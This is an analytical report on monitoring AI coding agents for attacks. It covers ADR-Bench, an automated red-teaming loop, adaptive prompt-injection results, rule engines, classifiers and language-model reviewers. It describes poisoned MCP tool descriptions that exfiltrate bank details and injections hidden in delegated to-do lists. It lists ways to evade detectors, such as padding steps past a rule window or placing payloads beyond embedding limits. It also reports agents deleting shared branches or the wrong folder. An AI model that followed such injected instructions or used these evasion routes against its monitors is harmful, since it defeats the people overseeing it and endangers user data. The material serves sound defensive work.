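ADR-Bench, Uber's own detector benchmark, has 302 tasks, 42 malicious and 260 harmless (the public repository lists 303). The tasks draw on 133 MCP servers with 729 tools, and about a fifth of the servers are malicious. Tasks average 28.5 tool calls, so an attack is mixed in with much more ordinary activity than in one of ATBench's nine-turn records.

Li and colleagues adapted some tasks from two earlier MCP benchmarks and wrote malicious ones based on public incidents, research and Uber's own threat intelligence. They also had GPT-4 write harmless variants of existing tasks, involving other kinds of business activity. Adding variety this way takes little effort, but the variants probably resemble the originals, and a model is unlikely to produce the half-finished code and abandoned experiments that make a real developer's session hard to read.

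ADR-Bench also has a policy store, a file of company security rules that a detector can consult. Each rule lists the roles it affects and the conditions under which it applies. With these rules, the benchmark can include non-malicious actions that the company forbids. This is useful because many workplace incidents are of this kind. However, when Li and colleagues removed ADR's access to the store, recall hardly changed. They suggest that most of the attacks break obvious security principles anyway. The current tasks are therefore a weak test of whether a detector can apply company policy.

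### Does it cover every technique?

According to Li and colleagues, ADR-Bench covers all 17 techniques in their threat list, while eight other benchmarks cover between three and six each. AgentHarm covers the most of the eight, with six, and AgentDojo covers four.

The same team wrote the threat list and ADR-Bench, so the benchmark's perfect score against that list was close to guaranteed. Other teams' benchmarks can score just as well against their own lists. MCPSecBench also has 17 types of attack, but they are different ones, grouped by which of four parts of the system an attacker targets. MCP-SafetyBench has 20 types and MSB has 12. Uber's comparison omits all three, as well as MCPTox. ADR-Bench would probably do badly against TraceSafe's list because it barely covers faulty arguments or outdated tools. Like the threat list, it also omits plain mistakes.

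ADR-Bench's coverage claim is useful if read narrowly. Its list of techniques isn't arbitrary, since it draws partly on outside sources, and the benchmark tests a wider range of attacks than AgentDojo. But coverage here means at least one task for each technique. The 42 malicious tasks average about two and a half per technique, and only five cover the whole tactic of abusing permissions, so detecting one more or one fewer of those would change the recall for that tactic by 20 percentage points.

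ADR has a further advantage on this benchmark. While examining a session, its detector can look up the same 17 techniques, along with advice on how to spot each one. The competing detectors ran with their own rules and patterns. Giving ADR this information is realistic, since a company would give its detector whatever threat intelligence it had. But the comparison partly measures knowledge of the benchmark's attack categories. A fairer test would use attacks from a list that neither ADR nor its competitors had seen.

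### How the ADR Explorer searches for attacks

Some of that advice comes from the ADR Explorer, a system that attacks the detector before Uber deploys it. Three agents work in a loop:

1. The Red-Teaming Agent starts from known attacks and produces variants by changing details or combining techniques.
2. The Eval Agent runs each variant in a sandbox and measures whether the attack works and whether it escapes detection.
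3. The Threat Intelligence Agent picks out valuable discoveries and adds them to the store of advice that the detector consults.

The Explorer ranks the variants by a score and uses the best ones to produce the next generation:

F = ε × σ × τ^α

Here ε is how far the attack progresses, σ is how harmless it looks, and τ is how much damage it could do. The exponent α controls how heavily damage counts, and Li and colleagues use α = 1.2.

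Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Attack A gets a long way and looks very natural but does limited damage, with ε = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and τ = 0.4. Attack B is clumsier but twice as damaging, with ε = 0.6, σ = 0.6 and τ = 0.8. If α were 1, both would score 0.288. With α = 1.2:

- A scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4^1.2 = 0.72 × 0.333 = 0.240
- B scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8^1.2 = 0.36 × 0.765 = 0.275

B now wins by about 15%. The exponent therefore gives damaging attacks only slightly more weight, enough to break a tie but not to make up for an attack barely running. Because the formula multiplies its terms, an attack that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. The formula has no separate term for whether the detector missed the attack. The closest term is σ, but an attack can look natural and still get caught.

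Li and colleagues state that the search is guaranteed to converge because ρ × μ is less than 1, where ρ is the share of variants that survive each round and μ is the number of new variants each survivor produces. For example, if each generation consists only of new variants, 30% survive each round, and each survivor produces three more, then 100 initial variants become 100 × 0.3 × 3 = 90 after one round, 81 after two, and 100 × 0.9^n after n rounds. After 44 rounds fewer than one is left, and the search has produced about 1,000 variants in all.

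This proves that the search ends after a limited number of variants, but not that it finds the worst attacks. If only 20% of variants survived each round and each survivor produced two new ones, the population would shrink by 60% a round. That search would converge just as surely, after six rounds and about 167 variants. Either search could discard an unpromising variant in the second round that would have led to a serious attack in the fifth. Either could also miss any attack that isn't a recombination of its starting set.

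The Explorer's practical value is also uncertain. Li and colleagues found that ADR caught fewer attacks without the store of threat advice, but analysts also wrote some of the entries in that store, so the test doesn't isolate the Explorer's contribution. Outsiders can't run a test that does, because Li and colleagues left the Explorer out of their repository.

### Attackers who adapt

Attacks in a fixed benchmark don't change when they fail, but real attackers revise theirs, as Simakov did when Cursor refused the first Jira ticket. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to automate this revision. It gives a language model the most successful injections so far and their success rates. The model suggests why the others failed and writes a new injection, which AutoDojo tests on the defended agent. The model has six rounds and isn't told which defence is in place, only whether each attack succeeded.

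The table compares how AgentDojo's standard attack and AutoDojo's attack perform against an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The first two defences are classifiers that screen text before the agent reads it. DataFilter is a language model that cleans the text, and DRIFT mainly restricts the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request.

| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
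|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard looks like the best of the four on the fixed test, but it is the second worst against an attacker with six tries. It also blocks harmless text that the agent needs. Both PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced clean utility, the agent's performance when it is not under attack, by between a quarter and a half.

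An attack's chance of success also depends on the user's request. When the user spelled out exactly what to do, AutoDojo got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time. That rose to 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The injection can then be another item on the list, so it doesn't have to look like an instruction. Employees delegate to agents to avoid spelling everything out, so a company should include requests like this in its tests.

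The adaptive attack gained much less against better models than against GPT-4o-mini, which is old and easily fooled. It raised success against PIGuard from 0.0% to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and against DRIFT from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of the protection evidently comes from the model's own resistance. However, the attack had only six rounds, which is very few. Ma and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others in which attackers with full knowledge of the defence and access to the model's internals raised attack success above 90% against many published defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern with a small open model, where adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that had done well against fixed attacks.

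A failed adaptive attack does not prove that an agent is safe. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with an automated attacker that learns by comparing better and worse attempts. The attacker received no signal to tell them apart, so it could not learn. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Vendors should do the same. A customer can ask how many attempts the attacker made and whether it had ever succeeded against an undefended agent.

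ATBench, TraceSafe and ADR-Bench are all fixed benchmarks, so they share this weakness. To evade a detector, an attacker would have to write text that makes the session look normal while still getting the agent to follow the instructions in it. That is harder than manipulating the agent alone, and the attacker usually can't see whether an alert went off. But anyone can download ADR's detector and test attacks against it in private.

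### From test tasks to real sessions

The best evidence that synthetic sessions are useful comes from ATBench. Li, Luo and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 further records from their generator and tested it on R-Judge, a benchmark built from real agent sessions. The model's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. Human judges rated the synthetic records 4.09 out of 5 for realism on average. The generator evidently reproduces some features of real attacks, but Li, Luo and colleagues warn against treating the records as equivalent to those of deployed agents. The records are also all in English.

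It is hard to predict a detector's score in production from its score on a benchmark. GPT-5.2 was 90.8% accurate on R-Judge and 69.0% accurate on ATBench. Both are reasonable tests of the same skill, but a company's opinion of the model would depend heavily on which result it had seen.

Uber's experience shows the same problem. ADR raised no false alarms on ADR-Bench, yet analysts judged 49% of the alerts they reviewed in production to be false positives. Many came from long sessions in which an agent was analysing a large codebase. Li and colleagues note that some of these alerts were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, not errors in the benchmark's sense, and that they didn't design the benchmark to reflect how often each kind of incident occurs. Both points are fair, but the benchmark's harmless tasks were still easier than harmless work at Uber. Benchmark developers put most of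 their effort into the attacks, but the harmless tasks deserve at least as much, because a deployed detector will spend nearly all its time on innocent sessions.

Fixed benchmarks are more reliable for checking that a change hasn't made a system worse. Uber reruns ADR-Bench and AgentDojo before it changes a model or a prompt in ADR. If recall falls between runs on the same tasks, something has probably broken, even if the tasks are unrealistic.

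A company could borrow TraceSafe's method to estimate how well a detector performs on the company's own sessions. It could take real sessions that analysts have already judged harmless, remove the secrets, and insert an attack into copies of some of them. The untouched sessions would measure false alarms, and the altered ones would measure recall. The company should include the longest and messiest sessions, keep part of the set hidden from the people who tune the detector, and replace some of the attacks every few months.

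## Detection by rules and trained classifiers

A detector takes a record of agent activity and determines whether to raise an alert. The simplest detectors compare one piece of text at a time with fixed patterns. More elaborate ones look for suspicious sequences of events or use models trained on labelled examples of attacks. All of them need much less computation than detectors that use a large language model to read and reason about each session, which the next section covers.

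| Detector | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern and entropy check | One piece of text | Compares it with known key formats and measures how random it looks | Suspected secrets and their positions | Flags harmless random-looking strings, misses passwords made of words |
| Sequence rule | Events in order | Looks for certain steps in a certain order | The rule's name and the matching events | Harmless work follows the same order |
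| Injection classifier | A document, web page or tool result | A small trained model scores the text | A score, usually from 0 to 1 | Misses reworded attacks, flags ordinary instructions |
| Session classifier | All the tool calls in a finished session | A trained model scores the session as a whole | One score for the session | Does worse on unfamiliar tasks, and gives its alert late |
| Provenance check | Events, plus links showing what led to what | Compares the links with templates | The mismatch | Needs a template for each kind of task |

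### Finding secrets by pattern and entropy

Many credentials have a recognisable format. Amazon's long-lived access key IDs, for example, consist of AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits. A regular expression is a compact formula for a text pattern, and one that matches these IDs is `AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}`. A scanner runs the expression over each prompt, file or command output and returns every match.

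The secret key that goes with such an ID is harder to find, because it is a 40-character string with no fixed prefix. For strings like that, scanners measure how random the characters look, often with Shannon's formula for entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string's characters that are character i, and the sum runs over each distinct character in the string. The result is in bits per character.

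The word `deployment` has ten letters, and only e appears twice. The other eight letters contribute 0.1 × log₂ 10 = 0.332 bits each, and e contributes 0.2 × log₂ 5 = 0.464, so the word has a Shannon entropy of 3.12 bits per character. The made-up key `k7Qz2RmX9vLd4TkW7nQb` has 20 characters. Three of them (k, 7 and Q) appear twice and 14 appear once, so its entropy is 14 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 = 4.02. A scanner with a threshold of 3.5 bits would flag the key but not the word.

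The method is cruder than this example suggests. The formula ignores the order of the characters, so the first 20 letters of the alphabet score 4.32, more than the key. It also favours long strings, because a string of n characters can't score above log₂ n. The first eight characters of the key score only 3.00, less than `deployment`. Hexadecimal keys use only 16 different characters, so they can't score above 4. Commit IDs, which appear throughout coding sessions and don't grant access to anything, are also hexadecimal, so entropy can't distinguish them from keys.

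Scanners can reduce these errors by setting minimum lengths and separate thresholds for different kinds of string, and by checking how the surrounding code uses each string. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, GitHub's AI-powered secret scanning now checks whether a program assigns the value to a variable and later passes it to something like a login header or a database client. This reduced customer-confirmed false positives by 75%, mostly by ruling out placeholders, test data and random identifiers.

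Such context helps less with missed secrets. The password `Summer2026` has a low entropy of 2.92 bits per character and matches no vendor's format, so a scanner may never flag it for further checks. Uber's prompt filter achieved high precision, but precision doesn't measure how many such secrets get through.

### Rules over sequences of events

A scanner can only find a secret that appears in the text it reads. An agent can upload a credentials file with one command without printing the contents, which leaves only the file's name in its log. A rule about the order of events can still detect the theft. The following rule matches the pattern in the Jira attack, where an agent reads untrusted text, then reads a credentials file, and then sends data out.

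```
state = 0
for each event in the session, in order:
    if state is 0 and the event reads text that outsiders can write:
        save the event; state = 1
    else if state is 1 and the event opens a credentials file:
        save the event; state = 2
    else if state is 2 and the event sends data outside the company:
        raise an alert with the saved events and this one; stop
```

Harmless sessions can trigger this rule too. Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade the library that handles card payments and check that it still works. The agent reads the library's release notes on the web, then opens the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep keys, to find the test key. It uses the key to send a trial payment to the payment company's test server. The session meets all three conditions and sends a credential outside the company, but the credential goes to the payment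 company that issued it.

The rule's author could add an exception for that server. The company would then need similar exceptions for its other outside services, and each exception gives an attacker a possible route out.

Each condition also needs an exact definition. Superagent's *Creating rules*, the documentation for a rule engine that works on agent events, gives this test for reading an environment file:

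```
event.event_type == "file.read" &&
event.file_path.matches("(^|/)\\.env$")
```

The test is written in CEL, a small language for writing conditions. It matches a file called `.env` in any folder but misses `.env.production`, because the pattern requires the path to end in `.env`. It could also miss an agent that prints the file with a shell command, if the log records a command rather than a file read.

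Numbat, an open-source monitor from the AI company Perplexity, also uses CEL. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, it collects data from hooks, logs and saved session files, and converts the events to a common format before applying its rules. A company can therefore write one rule for several agents, provided the conversion is correct. SAPinsider says operators can write and test their own rules without changing Numbat's code.

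Rules can also sort the alerts that existing security software produces. Detection.FYI, a catalogue of detection rules, lists one from Elastic that picks out endpoint alerts in which the suspicious process, or its direct parent, is an AI tool such as Cursor or Claude. This gives analysts a shorter list to start from. But the rule may not match if the agent starts the suspicious program through a shell, because the program's direct parent can then be the shell.

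### Quarry and Agent Threat Rules

Cisco released Project Quarry, an open-source rule language and detection engine, on 28 October 2026, according to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* (2026). It targets attacks that emerge only across a sequence of benign actions, according to Townsend's *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

Quarry analyzes the history of a session, including messages, tool calls, their results and MCP traffic. In an example rule from Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, Quarry raises an alert if an agent sends a request to an outside server within four steps of reading a credentials file. The rule allows either action on its own.

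When Quarry loads a rule, it compiles the rule into a symbolic finite automaton, a more formal version of the pseudocode above. The automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events arrive. "Symbolic" means that the moves depend on conditions, such as whether a path looks like a credentials file, so the rule's author doesn't have to list every possible event. For the four-step rule, the automaton could have a waiting state, one state for each step since the file was last read, and an alert state. If four steps pass without an outside request, it returns to the waiting state. Exact rules take little compute because the engine doesn't need to reread the session at each step.

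Quarry stops before processing any sessions if a rule has a syntax or logic error. This check can't detect when a field the rule relies on has disappeared from the logs after an update.

Conditions can also use trained models. For example, a rule might use an image model to look for instructions hidden in a picture, then exact logic to check which tools the agent called afterwards. Quarry also examines text in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters that hides a command from a simple text search. A rule that uses a model is subject to the model's errors, so it is less predictable than one that checks only paths and order.

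Quarry returns the events and fragments that matched, so an analyst can check the result. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* that Quarry doesn't block all threats by itself; other software can use its findings to warn, block or quarantine. Cisco uses Quarry in its AI Defense product and recommends checking any rule written by a language model before using it to block anything.

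Cisco used the published timeline of the Hugging Face intrusion to work out where Quarry might have detected the attack. As of late October, it hadn't run Quarry on the real logs. According to Antipov, specialists reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from the incident, most of which looked routine. A timeline is a selection of the important actions, so it can't show how many of the routine ones would also have set off alerts.

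The four-step window limits false alarms in long sessions, but an attacker can get around it by having the agent take five harmless steps between reading the file and sending the data. Those steps are easy to fit into a long coding session. A longer window would catch more of these attacks, but it would also raise more false alarms on sessions like the payment upgrade.

Agent Threat Rules (ATR), another open project, focuses on the text of an attack. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* (2026) describes more than 400 rules. Each rule specifies a field to inspect, such as the model's input or a tool call's arguments, and a pattern to find there, and comes with test cases. The two projects are compatible, and Cisco AI Defense runs a pack of ATR rules alongside Quarry. Other vendors have also published their rules, including Netzilo (2026), whose set covers multi-stage data theft.

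ATR's published recall varies widely across public collections of attacks. It caught 98.0% of a set of real jailbreak prompts, 66.0% of the attacks from the HackAPrompt competition, and 38.5% of a broader set from NVIDIA's testing tool garak. Its recall was between 1.3% and 5.0% on three other collections, and zero on PromptBench and PromptInject. These recall figures do not measure false alarms.

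Some of the low scores, such as those on AdvBench and HarmBench, matter less than they seem to because these benchmarks contain many plainly worded requests for harmful content, which rules about hijacked agents would not be expected to match. The zero on PromptInject is more serious because that collection consists of attempts to override an application's instructions.

Adam Lin, the project's maintainer, says every ATR rule in those evaluations had passed its own tests. A rule can pass its tests and still miss attacks because a regular expression matches particular wording, and an attacker can reword the same instruction in many ways. ATR covers all ten categories in OWASP's list of agent risks and 78 of 85 techniques in another framework. Those figures alone would give a buyer a very misleading idea of how many attacks the rules catch.

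### Classifiers that look for injected instructions

A trained classifier can recognise some reworded attacks that fixed patterns miss. Its developers collect texts, label each one as malicious or harmless, and use them to train a small language model to give malicious texts higher scores. The model converts a text into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into the score. The company chooses a threshold and flags or removes any text that scores above it.

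Many of these classifiers can read only a few hundred words at once, so the scanner has to cut long documents into pieces. This increases false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pieces and a document has 40 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. That figure assumes the errors are independent, although pieces of the same document tend to resemble each other. Long documents will still produce more false alarms than short ones. The cuts can also split an attack into two parts that each look harmless.

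A bigger problem is that harmless text often contains instructions. A project's README may list packages to install and a settings file to copy. If a developer has asked an agent to set up the project, the agent should follow those steps. The same instructions in a customer's complaint would be suspicious. A classifier that reads only the document can't tell these cases apart, because they differ in what the user asked the agent to do.

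This helps explain why PIGuard, one of the classifiers in the AutoDojo tests, did worst when the user had told the agent to follow any instructions in an outside list. Raising its threshold would block less harmless text but let through more attacks.

Some attacks contain no instructions. For example, a compromised tool server can return false information, such as a report that a safety check passed when it failed. To catch this tampering, a detector has to look at the agent's request, the server's response and the agent's next action.

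### Classifiers that judge a whole session

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested several ways to classify complete sessions. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, contains 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, drawn from 80 tasks such as managing files and searching the web. The attacks changed the arguments of a tool call, the tool's response, or both.

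Zavrak represents each session as a graph with one node per tool call. Edges link consecutive calls and calls where data seems to have passed from one to the other. If an agent reads a file and then sends an email containing the start of the file's text, the graph links the two calls directly.

Each node can carry two kinds of information, metadata and content. The metadata is the tool's name, the length of its response and a number calculated from the arguments. The content is two sentence embeddings, one for the call's arguments and one for its response. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a language model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

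The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. The measure doesn't depend on where a company sets its alert threshold.

With metadata alone, AUROC was 0.64. Adding content raised it to at least 0.89 for every method. The table gives results for the content embeddings, with recall and false-positive rates at each method's default threshold.

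| Method | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network (GAT) | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| Neural network without the graph | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

Random forest and XGBoost are tree ensembles, which combine many small decision trees, and they didn't use the graph. Zavrak pooled the embeddings by taking the average and the maximum of each number across all the calls in a session, which discards the order of the calls. The input to the best detector in the study therefore didn't show whether the agent read a file before or after it sent an email.

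That result makes sense for RAS-Eval, where the evidence of an attack is mostly in the altered text. But a detector that ignores order would probably do worse on the attacks that Quarry targets, where every step can look normal and only the sequence is suspicious.

Because content is important for detection, leaving it out to protect privacy can make detection harder. A company that kept OpenTelemetry's default of omitting message content would have to detect threats from something close to Zavrak's metadata. Zavrak cites another study whose classifier, trained on 35,000 synthetic OpenTelemetry traces, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

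The study's most useful finding for buyers is that splitting sessions at random between training and test sets can inflate a classifier's scores. Researchers often split them this way, which puts sessions from the same task in both sets. A classifier can then score well by learning which tools go with which task, without learning much about attacks. When Zavrak put every task entirely in one set or the other, a graph network's AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.640 with metadata and from 0.992 to 0.891 with content. Employees constantly give agents new tasks, so the lower figures are the better guide to performance in production.

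Results on ATBench were much weaker. The best method, random forest, had an AUROC of 0.784, caught 61.3% of unsafe sessions and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. ATBench's sessions are short, and many of its attacks are subtle. Zavrak split its records at random because they don't share a set of tasks, so paired scenarios may have landed on both sides of the split and inflated even this score.

XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.986 in a third test, which combined several datasets. But many of the harmless sessions came from a different agent framework, and Zavrak warns that the detector may have learned to recognise the source. RAS-Eval has a similar weakness because all its attacks target one model, GLM-4-Flash, while its harmless sessions come from eight. Zavrak found that metadata couldn't be used to identify the model, but the wording of the text still might be.

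Detection also varied with the type of attack. In one test run, a graph network caught 86.9% of the attacks that changed both the arguments and the response, but only 36.8% of those that changed just the arguments. Swapping one file path for another barely alters the embedding, even if the new path leads to a password file. A rule that lists sensitive paths could catch some of these cases. The embeddings also cover only the first 512 characters of each text, so an attacker could put the malicious part after that point.

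Training a classifier requires labelled attacks, which most companies lack. Zavrak reports that a graph network trained on 10% of the labels reached an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.944 when trained on all of them, and considers this amount of labelling practical. But in RAS-Eval, 10% of the training data includes roughly 300 attacks. Companies have many unlabelled harmless sessions, but training on these first didn't reliably help. A company would probably need to stage attacks on its own agents, and its classifier would then be best at catching similar attacks.

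Zavrak's detector works only after a session ends, because it needs the complete set of tool calls. It can find sessions for an investigator to examine, but it can't stop a file from leaving.

### Checking where data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and which actions led to others. A provenance-based detector uses this record to distinguish an agent that reads a password file and sends out its contents from one that reads the file and then sends out something unrelated. A sequence rule would treat both sessions the same.

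TraceAegis, a research system from 2025, builds layered provenance graphs from agents' execution traces and checks new sessions against learned templates. According to Zavrak, its reported F1 score is above 0.94, but it needs labelled templates for each scenario. This approach suits agents with repetitive jobs. A refund agent might always look up the order, check the company's rules and then issue the payment, so a refund without an order would stand out. Coding agents' work is too varied for a company to write templates for all of it.

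Tracking data through a language model is also difficult in principle. Once a ticket and a password file are both in the prompt, either could have influenced whatever the model writes next. A detector that links every output to every input makes almost every session look suspicious. One that looks for copied text, as Zavrak's graphs do, misses data that the agent has encoded or rephrased. Zavrak's method also skips responses longer than 1,000 characters to avoid accidental matches, so it can't link a long stolen document to the message that sends it out.

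MindGuard, another research system, tries to solve this by using the model's attention weights to work out what influenced a decision. These weights indicate how strongly the model drew on each part of its prompt. Its developers reported 94–99% average precision in detecting poisoned tools, according to Zavrak. Companies that use Claude or GPT through an outside provider don't have access to the weights, so only the provider could run such a check.

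### What fixed methods are good for

Rules work best for things a company can define in advance. A rule can reliably detect an agent the company has banned, a version of a package known to be malicious, or a session running without approval prompts. It can check every event with little computation and, as long as it doesn't call a model, gives the same answer each time. Superagent's *Rule language* tells rule writers to raise a rule's version number whenever they change its logic. The engine copies that number into each finding, so an analyst can tell months later which version of a rule produced an alert.

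Trained classifiers handle new wording better than rules do and still take little compute to run. Their results are harder to check, because a score of 0.83 doesn't show what was wrong. They also need retraining when tools and tasks change.

Neither rules nor trained classifiers work well when the same action can be right or wrong depending on what the user wanted. The agent at Uber that deleted "A B" along with "A" ran an ordinary delete command, and the error is obvious only to someone who compares that command with the request. A rule against deleting folders would also have blocked the correct deletion of "A", and a classifier trained on attacks would have been unlikely to flag the command.

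Company knowledge is similarly difficult to put into rules. Whether an agent may send customer records to an analytics firm depends on whether the company has a contract with that firm, which records the contract covers and perhaps which team the employee works in. A rule can include these facts if someone writes them down and keeps them current, which would be a large and permanent job at a company of Uber's size.

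Li and colleagues argue that static defences generalise poorly across attack techniques and company settings, as part of their case for using language models in ADR. They were promoting their own alternative, but ATR's recall figures and Zavrak's results on unfamiliar tasks support the point. Rules are therefore not enough on their own, though they are still worth using. A company can run exact rules on every event, act immediately on matches from the few rules that are almost never wrong, and send the other matches for a review that considers the user's prompt. In the payment example, the prompt would show why the agent needed the test key, and a list of approved services would confirm that it had sent the key to the right place.

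## Detection by language-model review

A language model can compare what an agent did with what its user asked for, which rules and small classifiers can't do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by a name pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

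A model reviewer reads the session as text, with instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict and usually an explanation. It can handle requests that nobody anticipated. But it costs more to run than a rule, may give different verdicts on the same session, and may have to read text that an attacker wrote.

### One session in ADR's two tiers

The ADR Detector splits the review between two models. In the published tests, GPT-4o did the triage (a cheap first check), and Claude Sonnet 4 examined whatever GPT-4o forwarded.

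Suppose an accountant asks an agent to check March's supplier invoices against the company's records. The agent opens the invoices and sends each one to `validate_invoice`, a tool on an outside developer's MCP server. The tool's description also contains a request for the supplier's bank details, so the agent includes them. Every call succeeds, and the agent reports that the invoices match.

The triage prompt lists signals such as typical injection phrases, requests that touch credentials or permissions, changes of privilege, and steps that are harmless alone but risky in combination. It also includes an instruction to escalate when in doubt. Bank details going to an outside tool should be enough to trigger escalation.

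Claude Sonnet 4 then investigates as an agent, with lookup tools of its own. It chooses which of three sources to consult:

- The tool's source code shows what `validate_invoice` really does. Suppose it compares the figures and then posts the bank details to an unrelated web address.
- The threat intelligence store, with its advice on known attacks, might have an entry on compromised components that fits this case.
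- The policy store might contain a rule against sending bank details to unapproved services.

The reviewer raises an alert, and the session goes to an analyst. If the code had only compared the figures, the session would probably have been harmless, but the agent's log would have looked identical.

Li and colleagues describe a similar case from an internal security contest at Uber. The attacker added a custom shell tool to an AI assistant, then told the agent to download and run a script, claiming this was a sandbox test. ADR connected the agent's reasoning to its tool calls and raised an alert that correctly identified the misuse.

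The source-code lookup works only for tools whose code the company can get. ADR-Bench includes the code for every server, but an outside company that runs an MCP server may not share its code, or may run something different from what it publishes. Some of the threat advice is also narrow. One published entry is an instruction to watch for expanded permissions in a tool called `config_manager`, which is of little use to a company without that tool.

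### How ADR compared with three other detectors

Li and colleagues tested ADR against three open-source systems.

LlamaFirewall is a guardrail from Meta. The tested version combined fixed rules with Llama Guard 3-8B, a small model that classifies prompts.

GuardAgent uses GPT-4o to check the agent's behaviour against 47 security policies drawn from OWASP guidelines and common business practice. It stores the policies in a knowledge graph, which also records how they relate to each other.

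ALRPHFS is the closest to ADR in design. It converts the agent's behaviour into an embedding and compares it with 301 stored attack patterns. A similarity of 0.8 or more counts as an attack, and 0.5 or less counts as harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 reviews only the cases in between. The comparison alone can therefore raise an alert, whereas ADR's triage only decides whether a session needs further review.

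| Detector | ADR-Bench attacks caught (of 42) | ADR-Bench false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo attacks caught (of 38) | AgentDojo false alarms (of 55) | Cost per ADR-Bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 | $0.024 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 | $0.001 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 | $0.012 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 | $0.459 |

ADR did best on both benchmarks, but its lead was much larger on ADR-Bench, which its developers wrote. On AgentDojo, ALRPHFS raised as many false alarms as ADR and missed six attacks. On ADR-Bench, LlamaFirewall flagged 19% of the attacks and 15% of the harmless tasks, which is hardly better than flagging tasks at random.

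Li and colleagues ran the other detectors themselves, after adapting the published code to their tests. They used default or recommended settings for LlamaFirewall and ALRPHFS, which is reasonable, but the developers of those systems might have adapted them better. Only ADR could look up the tools' source code. LlamaFirewall's cost was 38 times as high on ADR-Bench as on AgentDojo, which is odd for a system built around a small model, and Li and colleagues don't explain why.

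Independent results make LlamaFirewall's low recall more believable. Feng and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3-8B by itself on sessions from agents running four different models, and it caught between 0.5% and 7% of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard's developers designed it to judge chat prompts and replies, where the harm is usually visible in the text. Outsiders can also check Uber's comparison, because Li and colleagues released the code for the other detectors and instructions for repeating the tests.

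ADR's own results varied widely with the attacker's aim:

| Tactic | Attacks caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access and running malicious actions | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| Abusing permissions | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Getting around security controls | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Corrupting data or reasoning | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Exhausting resources | 4 of 4 | 100% |

These groups are small, but one out of five is still a bad result. A plausible reason is that an agent abusing a permission uses access it really has, through a tool that works as intended, so the source code shows nothing wrong. The reviewer would need to know what this employee should be doing with that access, and the prompt may not include that information.

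### What the review costs

Triage cleared 40.7% of the ADR-Bench tasks, at an average of $0.017 and 2.3 seconds each. The remaining 59.3% also went through the deeper review and averaged $0.029 and 29.7 seconds. The average cost of a task was therefore:

0.407 × $0.017 + 0.593 × $0.029 = $0.024

Li and colleagues report 200,000 sessions a day for 2026. Reviewing them at $0.024 each would cost $4,800 a day, or about $1.75 million a year, which is about $58 a year for each of Uber's 30,000 endpoints. Reviews take 18.5 seconds on average, so about 43 would have to be running at any moment.

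This projection assumes that real sessions are about as long as the benchmark's tasks and that triage escalates them about as often, which may not be true. Model providers charge by the amount of text, so reviewing an agent that spends an afternoon on a large codebase could cost many times the average. Many short sessions would lower the average. The projection also uses the prices of two models that are now out of date.

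Without triage, every task went to the reasoning agent and the average cost rose to $0.031, or $6,200 a day for 200,000 sessions. Triage therefore cut the cost by only 23%, although it cleared 41% of the tasks, because clearing a session costs more than half as much as reviewing it fully. If triage had cleared every session, the bill would still have been $3,400 a day, so a company that wants a much lower bill needs a cheaper triage model.

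Triage also sent more than half of the harmless tasks to the more expensive review. It escalated 179 of the 302 tasks, and only 42 of the 302 were attacks, so at least 137 of the 260 harmless tasks were escalated.

### What removing each part did

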